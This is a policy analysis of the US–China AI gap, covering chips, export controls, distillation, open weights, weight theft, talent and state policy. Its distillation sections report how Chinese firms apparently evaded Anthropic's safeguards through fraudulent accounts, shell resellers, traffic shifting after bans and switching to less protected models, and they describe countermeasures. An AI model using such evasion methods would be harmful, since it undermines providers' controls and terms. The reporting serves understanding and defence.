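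Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's next system connects 8,192, but data moving between distant chips must pass through shared links that can become congested. This design suits models that split their work into many small, separate parts. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's strongest area, but Huawei has not published measurements of how well they perform.

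Software is a further weakness. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier, and Huawei has designed the 950PR for one stage of it, reading the user's input. More recently, the delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

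The number of chips should not have been an obstacle. Several Chinese models from 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Fifty thousand chips half as fast as an H100 could train such a model in three or four days at 30% of their top speed, and in less than two weeks at 10%. It is harder to get that many chips to work together without constant failures. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese engineers have made progress on this problem, which DeepSeek and Huawei failed to solve.

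### Export controls, smuggling and rented chips

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants licences. The policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

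BIS now allows some sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Applicants must certify that the exports will not reduce the supply to American customers, according to the Institute for Progress. These licences could matter more than anything Huawei does in the next two years. If China bought three million H200s, it would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress estimates that, with enough chips of this generation, Chinese developers could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money.

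Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others who favour selling chips to China argue that tighter controls would make it self-reliant sooner, while sales would keep it dependent on American technology. The Institute for Progress replies that exports would do little to slow China's own chip industry. Huawei's inability to meet demand supports the Institute's argument, at least for now, since imported chips take few customers from a company that already sells everything it makes. Beijing has its own reason to limit purchases of American chips, since it wants Chinese companies to stop relying on them.

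Smuggling has also brought in large quantities of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. Horinger's equipment uses 170 megawatts, about a ninth of that. At the efficiency of Horinger's equipment, the smuggled chips would equal about 700,000 H100s, not far below Huawei's output for 2026. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt.

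Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. It used them over the internet while they stayed in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington had begun to examine these arrangements after the release of Kimi K3. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a new rule, which it said was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions.

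The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main provisions:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, which include Russia, Iran and North Korea. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too.
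- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States.

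The threshold is too low for frontier training. Running at 30% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to complete a training run of GPT-5's size, though they could train a typical 2025 Chinese model in three or four months. A developer might still rent small groups of chips in several unlinked data centres. These could run separate experiments but not a large training run, which needs all its chips on one network.

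The rental market changed quickly. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that earlier in November Nvidia had set its cloud partners abroad a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million. By 25 November, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers and the price of renting B300s was falling. Both price changes are what one would expect if Chinese customers were losing legal access. How much access they lose will depend on enforcement. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, and on six other firms in Southeast Asia. The rule could still change,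 since BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

### What compute does besides training

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute may have enough for one large training run and still fall behind, because most research compute goes to experiments. Suppose a leader has 100 units of research compute and uses ten for its final run and 90 for experiments. A follower with ten units could do the same final run, but it would have nothing left for experiments. It would have to either train a smaller model or rely on ideas that others have tested. Judging by the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, copying others' ideas has not removed the need for experiments.

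Large experiments can also reveal methods that save a great deal of compute in large models but show little benefit in small ones. A developer short of chips may never test these methods at the scale where they help. Epoch AI sees this as one reason why companies with abundant compute, mainly OpenAI and Google, produced many of the field's most important ideas, including reasoning models. Scarcity does force researchers to look for more efficient methods and makes risky designs easier to try, and DeepSeek invented several widely admired techniques under such pressure. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so they help the leader as well.

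Compute also limits how many copies of a model can work at once. The number of copies falls in proportion to the shortage, while the lag in months looks small because it grows only with the shortage's logarithm. A country short of chips must choose between serving more users and letting each copy reason for longer. If AI takes over more of the research, having fewer copies will also slow progress.

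Huawei's chips lag Nvidia's less in running models than in training them. To produce each fragment of text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than computing speed. The Ascend 950DT offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its 2028 output would have about 1% of the total computing power of Nvidia's but 3.2% of the total memory speed.

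### Why the gap may widen before it narrows

Nvidia's output could approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, more than four times this year's figure. Huawei, with only Chinese HBM, would make about one million. That estimate leaves out smuggled memory and chips with ordinary memory, so the true figure may be higher. But even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's chips are also improving faster, and Epoch AI expects their speed advantage to grow from about sevenfold to 17.5-fold by 2027.

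The argument that the gap will narrow later depends mainly on China making more memory. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is on course to increase the silicon wafers it starts for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about all Chinese manufacturers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output again by 2030, Huawei would make 6% to 9% as much as Nvidia, up from 4% today.

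Huawei will also release the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, three quarters earlier than planned, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), although it admits that it can't make enough chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) takes the faster schedule into account and still considers Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. Stacking layers of circuits in its AI chips would partly make up for SMIC's older machines, but Huawei plans to start doing this in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to.

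Forecasts become much less certain after 2030. A commenter on the forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gave China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute, because China might by then make its own advanced lithography machines while American companies run short of electricity. China has abundant power, but it currently lacks enough chips to use the surplus.

American policy may matter as much as Chinese manufacturing. Rhodium Group modelled two policies, each with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. Under the permissive policy, Chinese companies could rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under the strict policy, Washington would enforce the limits on rental and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The lags below come from the formula with G = 16, not from Rhodium Group.

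| Policy and Chinese chip production | Compute gap in 2027 | Compute gap in 2030 | Implied lag in 2027 | Implied lag in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive, weak expansion | 7 times | 5 times | 8 months | 7 months |
| Permissive, strong expansion | 7 times | 3 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| Strict, weak expansion | 12 times | 17 times | 11 months | 12 months |
| Strict, strong expansion | 12 times | 5 times | 11 months | 7 months |

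In three of the four cases, the gap is smaller in 2030 than in 2027. It keeps growing only if Washington enforces strict controls and Chinese factories also produce less than expected. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy between strict and loose controls is most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. Even a seventeenfold gap implies a lag of only about a year if Chinese developers remain as skilled as American ones and can still learn from them. But with that gap, China could run only one copy of a model for every 17 in the United States.

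## How copying shortens a lag

Chinese models lag less than their developers' shortage of computing power would suggest, and copying probably explains part of the difference. A follower can learn the leader's methods from papers or new employees, train on the leader's outputs, download published models, or steal.

Copying shortens a lag only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI applied this test in its April 2026 analysis of developers short of compute. If both sides gain equally from a new technique, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Copying alone can't take a follower past the frontier, although a follower that catches up cheaply has more money left to look for its own ideas.

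The channels differ in what they transfer and in what the follower must already have. The times below are rough.

| What the follower copies | What it gains | Time needed | What it must already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research and the know-how of new staff | Methods | Months | Skilled researchers, and chips for experiments and training |
| Outputs of a stronger model | Some of that model's skills | Days to weeks | Access to the stronger model, and a good model to train |
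| Published weights | A finished model | Hours | Chips to run it |
| Stolen weights | A finished model, perhaps an unreleased one | Hours, once inside | A way in, and chips to run it |
| Stolen methods | The leader's recipe | Months | A way in, skilled researchers, and chips for a full training run |

### Published research and hiring

In 2020 Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI released the first, o1, several companies released their own within months, some using much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

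A follower saves money partly because it knows the goal is reachable. The leader had to divide its resources among many ideas, while the follower can put its best people on the one that worked. But the follower still needs researchers who can fill in what the leader left out, and enough chips to test their guesses.

People who change jobs take knowledge with them that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed. Some researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, while others leave universities and small companies for the large ones. The leaders also read everything their rivals publish. Epoch AI therefore doubts that published research and hiring help followers much more than leaders, and thinks they probably don't make up for having a tenth of the compute, though it acknowledges that its evidence is limited.

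### What distillation can transfer

To distil a stronger model (the teacher) into a weaker one (the student), a developer sends the teacher many tasks, saves its answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. Strictly speaking, distillation means training the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it outputs, but those are useful too, especially if they include the reasoning that led to the answer. A student that learns from worked solutions doesn't have to find them by trial and error.

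Of the legal channels, distillation favours the follower most, because a leader has little to learn from a weaker model. When DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1 model, it showed how much a weaker model can gain from a stronger one.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
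| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored within ten percentage points of its teacher on every test. The smallest kept most of the teacher's score on MATH, the easiest test, but its AIME score was almost two thirds lower than the teacher's. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation works at almost any model size.

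The estimated saving in compute also depends on the test. Without distillation, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute to reach the same scores on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach them on MATH. There is little broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

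Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this evidence that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one. At the growth rate used earlier (G = 16), a threefold saving in compute shortens the lag by almost five months, and a fivefold saving by seven. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be three to five months behind instead of ten. Kimi K3's measured lag of about five months fits that range, but the Chinese average of seven does not, so the usual benefit may be smaller, or Chinese developers may be losing time for other reasons.

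Training on the teacher's answers takes few chips. About four billion tokens are enough to distil R1. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a thousand H100s could train the 32-billion-parameter student on that much text in under an hour. Most of the student's ability comes from its earlier pre-training, which Alibaba had already paid for. A student also needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings. This takes far more compute and requires environments in which the model can attempt tasks and get a score.

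### The accusations against Chinese companies

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

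Seven months later, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
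| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were SenseTime, which Anthropic said bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which ran a service reselling American models through a shell company. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers.

These volumes are much larger than distillation requires. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, 25 times what it takes to distil R1. If Alibaba's exchanges were the same length on average, they would total more than a trillion tokens. Not all of that was training data, since Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software and practice environments.

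The US government made a stronger claim in a joint advisory in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies and wrote that distillation was the "critical core" of their development and that Beijing probably knew about it. Some of the details are wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

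They also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. White House officials had made the same accusation in July. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable 5 had become public only 15 days before Kimi K3's launch (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). That is too little time to train such a model from scratch, but enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them late in post-training. Anthropic's September report supports the broader charge against Moonshot more than this one, since it mentions Fable as a target only in Z.ai's case.

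Other replies disputed that distillation is theft. Shen reported posts on X in which several AI researchers said that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but also defended distillation as a neutral and common practice and said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Mao Ning, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, had not read the advisory when she was asked about it, and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic was trying to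 "kick away the ladder".

Anthropic is the source of the figures and a competitor of the companies it accuses, but its account is detailed enough to make large-scale distillation likely, and the replies do little to rebut those details. SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for the lead, acknowledges in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that benchmark scores cannot show how much of the Chinese models' gains came from distillation and how much from China's own engineering.

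Anthropic argues that people who see Chinese models improve quickly may decide that export controls have failed, when part of the improvement came from American models. It adds that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. That is true of the reinforcement learning that follows, but much less true of training on the American models' answers, which takes so little compute that even tight controls would hardly slow it.

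### Measures against distillation

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban those accounts together. It makes some users prove their identity, uses automated classifiers to block requests that look like distillation, and has Claude summarise its reasoning, since a summary is less useful as training data. The American agencies want developers to share what they learn about these campaigns. They also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing why.

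The best evidence that safeguards can limit copying comes from Z.ai, which tried to collect Fable's answers on hacking tasks before it released GLM-5.3. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up because of Fable's stronger safeguards and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which Z.ai considered less well protected. Z.ai could therefore still copy from strong models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

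The reported volumes also rose steeply between February and September. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but the first round of measures did not stop the campaigns. Later measures may have done more. The reports of delays at Z.ai and Moonshot in November attributed them to both the crackdown on distillation and the new chip rules, so the effect of each is unclear. The most recent lag measured in months, Kimi K3's, dates from July, which is too early to show whether the later measures worked.

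tilmanr and Schaeffer would still give distillation priority over the other ways in which China draws on American AI, because it plausibly matters a great deal and is comparatively easy to fix. That depends on cooperation between American companies. A distiller needs only one good teacher, so the company with the weakest safeguards largely determines what it can learn.

### Open weights set a floor under every state

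A state with suitable hardware can use AI at least as good as the best model with published weights, even if it cannot train any model itself. This minimum rises with each better release and does not fall. Between January and May 2026, it was on average four months behind the best closed models.

Kimi K3 shows how much hardware a state needs to run a large model. At four bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Three servers with eight H100s each would hold the weights and leave room for the text the model is working on. A state with a thousand H100s, far too few to train a frontier model, could run about 40 copies, each serving many users at once.

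A state can also train an open model further on its own data, as Russian companies have done, or distil it into smaller models without needing an account that somebody could ban. However, having the model does not give the state the means to make the next one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code so that others can repeat the work. The developers of the strongest open models, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish only the weights.

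The floor rises only as long as somebody keeps publishing model weights, though one company near the Chinese frontier is enough. So far Chinese companies have kept publishing. Alibaba has moved furthest towards closed releases, offering Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own servers. This made little difference to the floor, because Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 three weeks after Qwen 3.6 Plus came out, and the open model scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, at 151.6 against 149.1. Moonshot also released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai released those of GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Baidu had earlier given up its closed approach after the success of DeepSeek-R1.

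Beijing may soon have more control over the release of Chinese models. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. Technology that is already public would therefore stay available, but even simplified licensing could let Beijing delay or block a future release.

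If all open releases stopped, states that depend on them would keep the models they have and fall another month behind each month. A state four months behind at the last release would be 16 months behind a year later, unless it found another source.

### Stolen weights and stolen methods

A thief who copied the weights of the leader's newest model could erase a lag in use overnight, because the weights are a file that already incorporates much of the leader's research. The stolen model might be better than anything on the market, since companies use new models internally before they release them. Such a file can spread quickly. In 2023, Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights appeared on public file-sharing sites about a week later.

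A state that stole a model could run only as many copies as its chips allow. With a thousand chips, it might run a few dozen. That could be enough for a team of hackers or a weapons laboratory, which need a small number of very capable copies, but it would not be enough to use AI across an economy.

A stolen model also goes out of date. The weights don't contain the training data, the software that managed the training run, or the record of what failed. When the leader releases its next model, the thief has to steal again or start to fall behind. The stolen model would still help the thief build AI. The thief could distil it without limits and use it as a research assistant, much as Alibaba used Claude, and no company could cut off access.

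Stolen methods for training a frontier model are of little use to a country without a large cluster of chips. China could use them, and they would help it for longer than a stolen model would, because better methods also improve every later model. But China would have to complete a full training run before it had a model built with them.

Security therefore has to protect both the weights and the methods. A company can keep its weights on a few well-guarded systems and limit how much data leaves them, but hundreds of employees need to know parts of the methods, and they could pass some of that on in a conversation. Insiders, including North Koreans who get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities, are a risk to both.

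### Withholding the strongest models

Distilling a model requires access to its answers, so a leader can protect its best model by keeping it from the public. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and as of September it had observed no attempts to distil either, only campaigns against models on general sale.

Withholding a model from the public delays distillers only until a public model is equally good. Mythos Preview launched in April 2026 with an estimated score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5, which SCSP lists at 163, went on general sale on 1 July. The two scores were calculated differently, but they suggest that withholding Mythos Preview delayed distillers by about three months in general ability. The delay was probably longer in hacking, where Fable's safeguards are strongest.

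Withholding the best model costs the leader revenue and keeps most of the leader's own economy from using it. A company that withholds alone may also gain little, because distillers can copy a competitor's released model that is almost as good. Withholding also does nothing to prevent theft, and a withheld model is the most valuable one to steal, particularly for a rival that has no other way to access it.

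If American companies jointly withheld their best models, the effects would reach beyond China. Russia, Iran and North Korea can get much of their most capable AI from Chinese open models, which are good partly because they are trained on the outputs of American models. If Moonshot or Z.ai had only weaker American models to train on, their own open models would be weaker some months later, and the lag in use would grow for every state that relies on them.

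## China: talent, money and the state

Copying helps only a developer that can already train good models, and China has about a dozen companies that can. It also has skilled researchers, plentiful electricity and a government that wants its AI industry to succeed. It mainly lacks chips. Its lag could shrink to nothing or grow to years, depending largely on that shortage, but also on whether China can keep its researchers, pay for the work and make frontier AI its priority.

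### Where top researchers train and work

One way to count top AI researchers is to see who presents papers at NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious conference. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, did this for 2019 and 2022. The Economist applied the same method to the December 2025 conference, using a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers.

| Share of NeurIPS researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
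|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Stayed in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | about a third | 58% | 68% |

China now trains a larger share of these researchers, and more of them stay. If the trend of the past decade continues, those working in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028. But the count probably overstates China's share, because Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little.

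Few of the Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States have gone back. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there and ten had moved to Chinese institutions. Even a small flow can matter, since one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot after taking a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

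Chinese researchers who go abroad for graduate school are increasingly returning home. By 2025, 28% of the Chinese NeurIPS researchers with foreign graduate degrees had gone back, up from 12% in 2019. Across all sciences, thousands of Chinese researchers are leaving the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), which lists uncertain American funding and suspicion of China among the causes. Returnees may also help colleagues who never left. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* links each additional returnee at a typical institution to a 17% gain in the quality of local scientists' research, although institutions that were already improving may attract more returnees.

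American AI also depends on researchers educated in China. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions took their first degree in China, the same share as took it in the United States. If the United States drove these researchers away, it would slow its own companies as well as speed up China's.

### Home-trained staff and scarce specialists

DeepSeek shows how far China can get with people it trained itself. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution published a study of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions.

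Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* exaggerates in describing China's frontier AI as the work of people who never left the country. Eighty of DeepSeek's authors had an American affiliation at some point, and they are the most cited group in the study. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers have had purely Chinese careers. Most of those with American experience now work in China, which Rogelberg (2026), reporting on Stanford research, described as a "one-way knowledge transfer".

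New graduates have good reasons to stay in China. Of the 14 students who left one Tsinghua University AI laboratory this summer, four joined ByteDance, one joined DeepSeek and three joined companies that grew out of the laboratory, according to 中国新闻周刊's *等不及毕业了！年薪600万抢人* (2026). The other six stayed in research.

People who can lead a large training run are much harder to find. A headhunter quoted by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*) thinks only about 200 people in China can do it. Researchers learn to do this by running experiments on thousands of chips, and one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan. China's chip shortage therefore also limits how many of them gain this experience.

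Competition for AI researchers has pushed up pay. In April 2026, Epoch AI put junior researchers' annual pay at about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. By September, according to 华尔街见闻, an ordinary researcher at a large Chinese company expected at least 2 million yuan (almost $300,000), about twice as much as a year earlier. The reported gap between American and Chinese pay is larger for top researchers. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, Bloomberg, 2026) relays a report that Guo Daya's package could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites reports of American packages worth up to $300 million over four years, about five times as much per year, though Meta called the reports false.

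Chinese researchers also change employers often. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, and that about 30 of them went to Tencent. These departures delay the company losing staff, but the methods people take with them help the industry as a whole. Cheng Ye'an, for example, was a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and then worked on Kimi K3 at Moonshot, mainly training it for coding, which is Z.ai's speciality. Some candidates describe their current employer's methods in job interviews.

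### What the spending figures miss

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, but the size of the difference depends on what analysts count.

| What is compared | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, from Stanford's 2026 AI Index | | | 23 to 1 |
| Capital spending in 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence | at least $350 billion | under $40 billion | about 9 to 1 |
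| The same American figure against Bank of America's estimate for China | at least $350 billion | up to $98 billion | about 3.6 to 1 |

The capital spending figures come from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. The American total covers Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. The Chinese total, from Bloomberg Intelligence, covers the major cloud providers. Luong does not name ByteDance among them, which may explain part of the disagreement.

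Figures for private investment leave out Chinese state money, as The Next Web (2026) noted. Much of that money passes through guidance funds, which governments set up to invest in favoured industries. According to Product Impact Pod's *Stanford's AI Index Proves the US Can't Buy Its Way*, these funds put about $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, and the total is about half of what the four American companies spent in 2025. Most of it predates the current kind of AI model. The 23-to-1 ratio is therefore misleading, but counting state funds would not come close to closing the gap.

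Spending totals also do not reflect differences in cost. Chinese developers pay lower salaries and often less for electricity, and when they rent chips abroad, the rent does not appear as capital spending. But more money does not help them buy chips that companies are barred from selling to them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Two years later DeepSeek was raising large sums from investors, so money may have started to matter too.

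Low prices make it harder for Chinese companies to fund research from their own income. In January 2026, Moonshot charged about $1.20 per million tokens for Kimi K2.5, while OpenAI charged $4.81 for GPT-5.2, which had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Chinese consumers are also less willing to pay for software. MiniMax raised $619 million from its Hong Kong share listing, about as much as Anthropic spent on compute in five weeks of 2025. The shortage of money slows frontier work, and it would hold China back more if chips became easier to buy.

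### What the state speeds up and slows down

Private companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and ByteDance, build China's best models, while the state backs research institutes such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The companies compete for staff and customers, which spreads good methods quickly but divides a small supply of chips. At the growth rate used earlier (G = 16), pooling the compute of four equally large companies in one developer would cut that developer's lag by six months. Beijing could try this faster than it could build new chip factories, but it would lose some of the competition that has produced good ideas.

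Government plans put more weight on using AI than on building the most capable model. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025 to bring AI into science, industry, public services and government. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative creates customers for Chinese developers, but chips serving factories and ministries are unavailable for research, so in the short run it may do little for frontier work or even slow it.

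In its proposals for the 2026 to 2030 Five-Year Plan, the Communist Party called for wide use of AI in industry and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Epoch AI sees signs in the plan that China may push harder for AGI. New chip factories take years to build, so the plan would probably affect frontier AI most near the end of the decade.

China has ample electricity for AI, so power supply isn't what holds it back. It generated 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022, about twice as much as the United States, and its spare generating capacity has never fallen below 80% of demand. Huawei's large Horinger site would use only about one six-thousandth of China's 2022 output if its equipment ran all year. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' power bills by as much as half. These discounts partly offset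 the extra energy that Chinese chips use for the same work.

**Censorship** slows releases more than research. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". Those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. The rules exempt systems that aren't offered to the public in China, so a developer can train a stronger model before having to comply. The burden could grow, as Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, ABC News reported.

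**Travel controls** keep researchers and their knowledge in China. They began at DeepSeek early in 2026. Top researchers at other companies then had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By May, leading staff at Alibaba and elsewhere needed official approval to go abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). In September, the government extended the rule to the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing Bloomberg. That month, China also introduced exit bans for anyone the authorities consider a danger to "industrial or technological security" (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

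These controls may prevent China from losing some researchers now. TMTPost's *Meta and ByteDance Escalate AI Talent War in Silicon Valley* reports that Meta hired researchers from ByteDance in 2025. But the controls also give ambitious students who expect to lose the right to travel a reason to leave early and stay away, and give Chinese researchers in California a reason not to come home. They also cut researchers in China off from conversations with foreign colleagues, one of the ways methods spread. Over several years, the controls will probably slow China's frontier work.

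Beijing has also restricted foreign money. It forced Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, and then moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology. Founders who cannot sell to a foreign company will find it harder to attract investors, and Chinese developers already have much less capital than their American rivals.

### A race to AGI or cheap AI everywhere

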